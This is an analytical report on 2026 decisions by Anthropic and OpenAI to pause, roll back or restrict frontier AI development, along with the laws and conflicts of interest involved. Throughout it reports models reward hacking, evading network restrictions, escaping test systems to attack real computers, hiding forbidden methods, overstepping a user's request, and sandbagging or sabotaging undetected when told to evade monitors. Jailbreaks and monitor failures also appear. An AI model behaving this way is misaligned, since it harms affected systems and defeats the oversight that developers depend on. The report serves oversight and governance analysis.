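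The study measures written commitments, so low scores do not prove that the companies behave badly. A company may do more than it promises, or ignore its own policy. Scoring also involves judgement, and some of the criteria may require more precision about AI risk than anyone can honestly offer. But vagueness about who may stop a run is hard to blame on immature science, because a company can settle that in a paragraph.

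The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Anthropic's score of 34% predates version 3, so it includes credit for any pause commitments the company has since withdrawn.

### Legal duties during development

The EU comes closest to a legal stopping rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

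Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory defines points during development at which it will run lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of training computation. It may continue development only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin. Every signatory must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, so their legal responsibility extends to abilities that are on no list.

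The developer writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and order a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. These powers apply more to the released model than to the development run, and a signatory's lenient judgement of its own model may be hard to challenge if it was made honestly.

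California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework covering catastrophic risks from internal use of their models as well as from release. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which can happen during training. The deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

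The law does not name a capability at which training must stop, and it does not let the state order a hold. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. At the chip rent assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle for five hours costs the same amount, so the fine alone would rarely make a six-week hold the cheaper choice. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

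Developers can also choose which promises to expose to that risk. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described its separate Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California therefore probably cannot fine a company for breaking a promise to halt that appears only in its voluntary policy.

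New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, much as California does, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability during a run, but has had no incident, will still decide for itself whether to stop.

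## What developers did in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI responded to surprises by discarding some training, pausing runs, delaying a release and limiting models to selected users. They relied largely on their own judgement, and neither the laws described above nor their own frameworks determined the response to most of these surprises. The companies also wrote most of the accounts, which are detailed about safeguards but often vague about when a pause began and who ended it.

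### A rollback in February

In February, during Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Both are forms of reward hacking, in which a model collects rewards without doing the task as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks that had caused them. The rollback made sense because Anthropic could trace the habits to particular tasks.

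Other reward hacking continued. Anthropic used software to review several hundred thousand records of the model's attempts at training tasks. The model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of them and succeeded in about 0.01% (about 150 and 30 per 300,000 records), each time to make its task easier. Anthropic was concerned but could not tell whether the model would do this in real work.

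### A 24-hour review before staff used the model

Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic staff could normally use a new model as soon as tests during training indicated that it was ready. But Anthropic worried that this model might damage internal systems, so a small group tested it for 24 hours before other staff could use it.

Teams working on alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from staff, checked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and pressed the model to steal its own parameters, which it refused to do. They found no sign that it was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own. Research leaders reviewed the teams' recommendation, and Anthropic opened the model to staff on 24 February.

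Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations belonging to every other user. Another posted internal technical material on a public website. In rare cases, a version used a forbidden method and then tried to hide it. Anthropic is fairly confident that these were reckless attempts to finish a task and that the model had no hidden goal.

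The review missed this behaviour partly because the automated tests could not convincingly imitate long working sessions. The small group also used the model in fewer ways than the whole staff later did, and the short deadline led testers to look for obvious failures. Rare behaviour is also hard to find in a day. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 realistic outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

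The review took only a day and was worth doing, but a clean result was weak grounds for opening the model to most staff at once. Anthropic could have added users in stages and kept the model away from important systems until the model had been monitored in use for some weeks. Anthropic later adjusted the training several times, and by April it had seen no equally severe behaviour from the final version. It plans to repeat the review for future models, with a rehearsal on an earlier checkpoint and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

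Early reports also overstated the model's benefits. In the first weeks, staff credited the model with several major research contributions of its own. Anthropic followed these up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. For some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified.

### The limited release in April

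On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software could do the same. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

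The company monitored these users for misuse but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. The main safeguard was therefore the choice of users. That can work for 50 organisations with reputations to protect, but would be very weak protection for a public product.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn a flaw into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. When Anthropic decided to limit the release, no public test was hard enough to measure this ability, so the company relied on attacks that the model had built against real software.

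Harder tests appeared within weeks. On ExploitBench, the model gained full control of the target program for 21 of 41 known flaws, while no other model tested under the same conditions did so for any. On a broader test called ExploitGym, it succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was right not to wait for these results, because a few verified attacks had already shown that the ability existed, and the later scores mainly measured how reliable it was.

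By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals. An exception for one model thus became a permanent way of releasing this skill. The expansion made the original safeguard harder to maintain, since Anthropic had to vet many more users.

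### Was the cyber skill unplanned?

Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skill to general improvements in its capabilities. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also reports that the company did not train the model on security tasks.

There are reasons to doubt that the skill was an accident. Cyberattack is close to an ideal subject for reinforcement learning, because there is a huge supply of freely available software to practise on and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one. Anthropic already had the tools, because it trains models to write software and tests them for dangerous cyber skills. Sudden gains in one area also tend to come from training aimed at that area. On this view, Anthropic probably added cyberattack tasks to the model's training.

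This argument is speculation from outside the company. Anthropic's account is better evidence because the company knows what it trained the model on, though outsiders cannot check that account. The two explanations also overlap, since a model has to learn to find faults in programs before it can repair them, and ordinary programming tasks can therefore teach much of what an attacker needs.

If the skill came from general training, every developer of a strong programming model should expect something similar and test for it, whether or not the developer wants the skill. If it came from special tasks, a developer could leave them out, but a less careful rival could add them at fairly low cost. Either way, the strength of the skill could still be a surprise, and the Cybench forecasts suggest that it was.

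### Was it overstated?

A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks from known flaws, and compared the result with the trend since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

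Some sceptics had found the two models roughly equal, which was reasonable at the time because the results they used came from an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Other tests were too close to saturation to show a difference between the models.

The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier AI tools.

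*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an independent test of complete attacks on a simulated company network. Taking control of the network requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The network also had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could have taken control of a well-protected company's network.

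Anthropic's claim seems sound for building attacks but unproven for finding flaws. The decision to limit the release depended mostly on the part about building attacks, since criminals can do little with a flaw they cannot exploit.

### Repairs to Anthropic's training in April

The February rollback had dealt with a few faulty tasks, but Anthropic was creating new tasks faster than its staff could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model for its written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments (the tasks and simulated computer systems in which models train) for about a month. The freeze did not in itself stop training. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments and restored those only after repairing them.

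To test how much such faults matter, the company later trained a model on 80 real environments that models could cheat in, then placed it in simulated versions of that summer's security incidents. The model tried to break out of its test system and attack other computers, to a greater degree than the original model or Anthropic's public models did. Because the experiment used an unusually high concentration of bad tasks, it doesn't show how much harm a few would do in a normal run. Still, it gives developers reason to consider a hold when they find reward hacking, even if the individual cheats look trivial.

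### The US order in June

In June, Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had safeguards against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5 ran without them for selected partners. Anthropic said those safeguards were extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

On 12 June, three days after Mythos 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic turned both models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the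 use of export controls, which limit the technology foreigners may receive.

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* that the order arose from a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, which let users search software for flaws. Anthropic objected that the weakness was minor and that rival models such as GPT-5.5 had it too. The government had given the company little documentation, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the response.

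The order concerned access and did not require Anthropic to stop training. But it covered foreign employees, so it could have interrupted development work. By 31 August Anthropic was again referring to customers who used Fable 5, so the suspension of that model lasted less than 12 weeks.

### Two separate triggers at OpenAI

In July Hugging Face detected and contained an AI agent that had broken into its systems. About a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI announced that it had investigated and found its own models responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on cyberattack tasks, with their usual refusals reduced. Astra was not involved.

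OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including some of Astra's training. During the pause, staff isolated the training systems more strongly, attacked them to find weaknesses, and monitored more runs.

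The second trigger was Astra's own cyber skill. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of this skill, and it announced this the next day. It paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

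Press accounts often treat these events as one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) discusses the pause alongside OpenAI's promise to stop development at the Critical threshold, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* presents both events as background to the pause. OpenAI encouraged the confusion by introducing the two developments together in its post of 18 August. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

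OpenAI's two-week pause had ended by 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. On 1 September OpenAI also described the pause as following the Hugging Face incident. The pause was therefore a response to something models had done because of poor containment, whereas the later concern was about what Astra might be able to do. Better capability tests would have helped with Astra, but they would not have secured the test system that other models escaped.

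### How OpenAI resumed work on Astra

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run, meant for future versions of Astra, beyond the two-week pause. This hold is harder to attribute to one trigger. In mid-August the company wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first, and it later said it had also been raising safety and security requirements for the training systems. It restarted the run on 28 August. If the hold began with the two-week pause, it lasted at least three and a half weeks.

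Four days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, at which its framework requires a halt. The hold could end before this announcement because OpenAI had begun it while the evidence was still uncertain, which also avoided several weeks of training a possibly dangerous model under the old controls. But OpenAI wrote the new security requirements during the hold and judged for itself when it had met them, so outsiders can infer little from the restart about how strict they were.

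OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI described Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, though some accounts call the release limited. OpenAI restricted only the most advanced cyber work, at first to a small group of testers and then to a programme for defenders. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold two days before the release.

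The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But about one attempt in 12 still got past this layer of protection, and OpenAI relied on other layers to stop those.

OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is weaker evidence if there were few tests. With 50, for example, it would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Astra might also have recognised that it was being tested.

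However, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors partly rely on. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI had seen little sign that Astra would do this unprompted, and it released the model while continuing to investigate. The release may have been reasonable, but a condition for resuming should cover findings that a monitor has become weaker. OpenAI could have set a minimum detection rate before the tests and published whether Astra met it.

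### Anthropic's pauses that summer

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These happened during cyber evaluations where an outside company had mistakenly left the internet connection open. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a separate test, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

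Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. It also paused the higher-risk RL environments for those models for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company said it needed time to install live monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test systems.

Before resuming its own evaluations, Anthropic built a detector that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It adapted the detector for training, because a model that loses rewards whenever the detector catches it might learn to avoid detection. Outside testers had to agree that, by default, they would cut the test system off from the internet, check this before every evaluation, tell the model what it may not touch, and monitor it live.

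By 31 August both kinds of evaluation and most reinforcement learning were running again. Some high-risk environments remained on hold until a person had reviewed them, and others until Anthropic had improved the detector. This is a good example of resuming in parts, because each remaining hold had its own condition for ending.

Most training had restarted before Anthropic understood how serious the incidents were. It had at first considered them closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

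The same study partly supports the decision to resume, because the new live detectors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident because the model's explanation led it to conclude that nothing was real. Detectors that can block an action are therefore a better basis for restarting a run than a monitor that only reads records later.

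In August, Anthropic also found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it. A second search covered 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate for an initial eight weeks with access to records and staff.

### Surprises that were mainly valuable

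On 24 November OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Researchers usually design proteins with specialised biology models, but OpenAI's general-purpose models could do it by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five chosen targets, which is a first step towards many drugs. About 11% of the designs worked, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature.

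Specialised models helped supply the protein sequences and select candidates, so the 11% figure is for the combined system. Laboratory tests were the right response to a surprising benefit, because a plausible design on a screen is weak evidence that the molecule works. Better protein design could also help someone make a toxin, so a developer that confirms the benefit should test for that danger too before publishing a method.

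The findings in cryptography were harder to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptographic methods, the mathematical techniques that protect data and identities online, and informed the US government. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. In early December, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg, the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency.

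On 5 December the companies issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The same month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries would not stay inside one country or a few companies.

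Goldwasser's argument is strong against a long pause, because another team may find the same weakness and engineers need years to replace a cryptographic method that millions of devices use. The argument is weaker against briefly delaying publication of the details while those engineers begin. Stopping a training run also would not contain the danger, because somebody can use knowledge of the weakness without access to the model.

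### What led to a halt and what only restricted access

The table puts the year's main decisions side by side.

| Case | Trigger | Response | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, February | Reward hacking | Rollback | Three days of training lost |
| Mythos Preview, February | Signs of strong general ability | Delay to staff access | 24 hours |
| Mythos Preview, April | Skill at building cyberattacks | Access for selected partners only | No general release planned |
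| Anthropic's RL environments, April | Faulty training tasks | Freeze on changes | About a month |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government order | Access suspended for all customers | Under 12 weeks for Fable 5 |
| OpenAI's latest models, summer | Hugging Face incident | Pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | Need for stronger safeguards and evidence of alignment | Hold | Until 28 August |
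| Astra, August | Possible Critical cyber skill | Pause in some activities, later release | 27 days from warning to release |
| Anthropic's riskier RL environments, summer | Unauthorised actions by models | Pause | Several weeks, longer for some |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Discovery of the weaknesses | Restricted access to the findings | Still in force on 5 December |

The companies stopped training mainly in response to things models had done, and usually restricted access when the concern was a model's capabilities. Astra is only a partial exception, because much of its development continued. One likely reason for the difference is that misconduct often reveals a fault engineers can repair, such as an open network connection, and training can resume once they have repaired it. Engineers have no similar repair for a cyber skill that came from general training, so the developer has to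 decide who may use it and under what safeguards.

This pattern does not cover a model that is dangerous but has not yet misbehaved. The 24-hour review was the clearest attempt to act on a model's abilities alone before wide internal use, and it was also the shortest measure of the year. OpenAI did more for Astra, but only after the Hugging Face incident had forced it to rebuild its controls.

The length of a pause mostly depended on how long the engineering took. When a pause began, neither company published the test results that would end it. Both found important problems late or with outside help: OpenAI confirmed that its models were behind the breach only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice an incident in its own records. A stopping rule triggered by incidents therefore also needs someone to search for them regularly, including in tests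 that outside companies run.

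## Conflicts of interest inside AI companies

The people who search an AI company's records for incidents usually work for that company, as do the people who decide whether to stop a run. Clinical trial sponsors have a similar stake in the outcome, which is one reason an independent committee sees the results first. AI companies mostly judge their own models, so it matters who benefits from each possible conclusion.

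### Who gains when a run continues

Stronger models attract customers, so a company that delays one may lose business. Nolan reports that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing over which was more careful, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a rival's better model. Both were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings at the time. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so an engineer who recommends a long hold may be putting personal savings at risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for outside evaluators and explains that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Most employees who evaluate models inside AI companies would probably not meet that requirement.

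Computing contracts add to the pressure to continue a run. Developers reserve chips and data centres years ahead and must pay for them whether or not a run is using them. An executive who has promised lenders a return on a data centre may still want the run to continue, even though a payment due either way is no reason to do so and the idle chips can often do other work. Such commitments may have shortened some of the holds in 2026, but this is only a suspicion.

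The evidence for rivalry is stronger because the companies discuss it openly. Anthropic gave it as a reason for withdrawing its promise to pause, and OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival goes first. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. The executives would have had less need to ask for such a mechanism if they had felt free to slow down alone. The letter could also reflect a wish to restrain competitors, but that motive also comes from rivalry.

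There is little direct evidence that researchers' pride creates a conflict of interest, though people who have spent a year on a model want to see it finished. Anthropic's staff at first credited Claude Mythos Preview with larger research contributions than a closer look supported. That may have been ordinary excitement about a new tool, and nobody has shown that it affected a decision about a run.

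### The decision when others bear most of the loss

The earlier decision example counted all the harm from a dangerous capability, whoever suffered it. A company's own loss has a ceiling, since it can't lose more than it is worth, and its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Suppose the developer bears a tenth of the loss, 500 units instead of 5,000, and people outside the company bear the rest. The other numbers stay the same. From the developer's point of view, the expected values become:

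Continue: 100 − 500p

Investigate: 70 − 120p

Halt: 0

When only some losses count, continuing is better than investigating if the probability of danger is below about 8%, and halting is best only if it is above 58%. When all losses count, the 8% threshold falls to 0.7%.

| Share of the loss the developer bears | Continue | Investigate | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (5,000) | Below 0.7% | 0.7% to 12% | Above 12% |
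| Half (2,500) | Below 1.4% | 1.4% to 22% | Above 22% |
| A tenth (500) | Below 8% | 8% to 58% | Above 58% |

If the probability of the loss is 7%, a developer who would bear a tenth of it gains about 3 units by skipping the investigation, while everyone else loses about 280. This can happen even when nobody lies and the developer estimates the danger perfectly.

The example is unfair to developers in one respect, because outsiders also benefit from a useful model. If the developer keeps only half of the 100 units, it should switch from continuing to investigating at about 5%, so the bias shrinks but remains large. If it keeps only a tenth of the benefit, matching its share of the loss, it would continue below 2% and halt above that. It would never investigate, because the investigation costs 10 units and the most it could gain from the capability is also 10. Companies may therefore do too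 little testing even when they have no reason to favour continuing, because much of a test's benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

The one-tenth share is invented, like the other numbers. Lawsuits, insurance and damage to a company's reputation would raise it, while a disaster that nobody could trace to a particular model would lower it.

### Who gains from declaring a danger

The publicity a company gets from calling its model too dangerous to release doesn't by itself show that the company exaggerated. Epoch AI examined Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks and found them largely accurate, and a company looking only for publicity could have sold the model more widely.

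A company might also use a safety pause as an excuse for a delay or a disappointing quarter. Some commentators suggested this about OpenAI's two-week pause, after press reports that its revenue growth had lagged Anthropic's and its losses had deepened. This theory depends on investors forgiving caution more readily than incompetence. It is weak because a pause in August can't explain revenue from the spring, and training a future model earns nothing until customers can use it. OpenAI also had a real break-in to respond to. The suspicion would be more reasonable if a company announced a pause without naming an incident, a test result or a condition for resuming.

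Safety teams have interests of their own, because a serious danger makes their work more important and may bring them staff and money. Anthropic's account of spring 2026 shows how many resources a recognised danger can bring. The company says it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, so the safety teams don't appear to have been trying to keep the borrowed staff.

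Blame can also distort a safety team's judgement. Suppose an official would take full blame for a disaster but receive only a tenth of the credit for a useful product. In the example, that official would value the capability at 10 units and the possible loss at 5,000, and so would halt whenever the probability of danger exceeded 0.2%. The official would also see no point in an investigation that cost 10 units. A company can therefore have executives who continue too readily and safety staff who stop too readily, with neither group wanting to pay for the test that might settle their disagreement.

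This bias towards stopping is probably the less serious of the two at present. Executives make the final decisions, and a mistaken pause usually delays a run by only weeks. There is no public evidence that a safety team invented or exaggerated a danger in 2026.

### Governments as interested parties

Governments that could act as a counterweight to companies may want the capability themselves. Spies can exploit software flaws as long as nobody repairs them. The US National Security Agency both protects American government systems and collects intelligence from foreign ones. When it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave cryptography research to a small team in contact with the agency, it may have wanted to protect the public from premature disclosure, to learn about the weaknesses before other countries did, or both. Either motive would explain the request, and nothing published so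 far shows which mattered more.

The June order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is similarly ambiguous. It cut off foreign nationals but not Americans, who could misuse a model just as easily. Export controls normally make this distinction, so it is weak evidence that officials wanted to keep the capability in the country. A government that uses a company's models is also a customer that a halt would hurt.

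### Who can overrule whom

At OpenAI, leadership can decide without waiting for its safety advisers, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The person responsible for revenue at each company therefore has a large say in whether a run continues. A board of directors could correct bias in these decisions if it has the information and the time.

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found board-level risk committee oversight at only three of the 12 developers. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver, the only two with a designated risk committee, each scored 90% on this criterion. Anthropic has no such committee but scored 25% because its board approves the safety policy and receives reports. It was also the only developer with a clear oversight body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The study concluded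 that at most of the companies, the chief executive keeps substantial discretion without enough challenge from the board.

A board also needs sources of information that don't depend on the chief executive. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies have adopted. Managers who run the business are responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as compliance and security advise and challenge those managers. Internal auditors check whether the whole system works, and they report directly to the board so that no manager can edit their findings. Internal auditors can also receive complaints from whistleblowers.

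Seven of the 12 developers, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI scored 50% on challenging management, for its Safety Advisory Group, and no company scored higher. The study could not determine whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was there to make decisions or to challenge them. The officer approves training and release decisions and also oversees the policy, and so may have to check decisions they approved themselves.

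These scores describe published policies, and a company may have better unpublished arrangements. Having an audit department also doesn't guarantee independence. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can capture internal auditors, and that auditors can only report failings they recognise. Auditors who understand accounting controls but not AI might approve a capability test that a good AI researcher would reject.

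A company that writes its own rules can also change them when convenient. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies, warns in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that people rationalise when they change rules close to a release. He also credits Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing embarrassing faults, which a company concerned only with its image would have left out.

### Flags that reviewers dismissed

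Bias among a company's leaders is hard to observe, but Anthropic has described a case much lower in the organization. Its automated monitors flagged some RL environments as faulty, for example because a model could earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers then judged each flag. Anthropic found that they sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company suspects that imperfect checking of its environments contributed to the summer's incidents.

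Reviewers under pressure to keep a run going have a reason to dismiss flags, and so do engineers who built the environment. But Anthropic does not report how many flags its reviewers dismissed, who the reviewers were, or whether they had a stake in the outcome, so bias is only one possible explanation for the dismissals.

Overwork is at least as likely, because in spring 2026 Anthropic was creating environments faster than its staff could check them. The monitors were also imprecise. If one environment in ten is faulty and a monitor is as accurate as the test in the decision example, two-thirds of its flags will be false alarms. A reviewer who correctly dismisses two out of three flags all week will eventually dismiss a real one. Some faults may also have been subtle, such as a loophole that only a much stronger model would find.

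Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by having other people recheck a random sample of dismissed flags. If reviewers were tired or confused, mistakes should be most common when they had many flags to judge, regardless of who built the environment. If they were biased, mistakes should cluster among reviewers who worked on the run, or just before a deadline. Anthropic has said it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with environment owners to make the monitors more precise. Those changes should help with overwork and confusion but would do less about bias, particularly if owners can influence how the monitor judges their own work.

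### What outside evaluators depend on

An outside evaluator has no product to protect, but it needs a company's permission to study an unreleased model, and a company that dislikes a review can make the next one harder to carry out. METR, the non-profit that Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in after the summer's incidents, discloses on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models) for evaluations, research and engineering.

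In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to check Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where accountants could not audit a company run by people they had lived with or dated. The point about authority is the strongest, because careful hiring could reduce the social ties but would not stop a company from ending the arrangement. The social ties show that a conflict could exist, and METR's disclosure of them counts somewhat in its favour.

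In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so somebody independent should see it and report reasoned conclusions. That argument makes sense, but evaluators who work in a company's offices and on its computers are hard to describe as operationally independent of it.

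Outside review can be useful even before the reviewers reach a conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the January incident that its first search had missed. While assembling records to share with METR, its staff came across another set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Anthropic might have found them eventually, but preparing for an outside reader made it look again within weeks.

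### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's published reviews are the best evidence of how this kind of check works in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic's Risk Report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

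Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and thought, based on examples missing from the public one, that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection weakens as models become more capable, so a low risk in July is a poor argument for continuing the next run.

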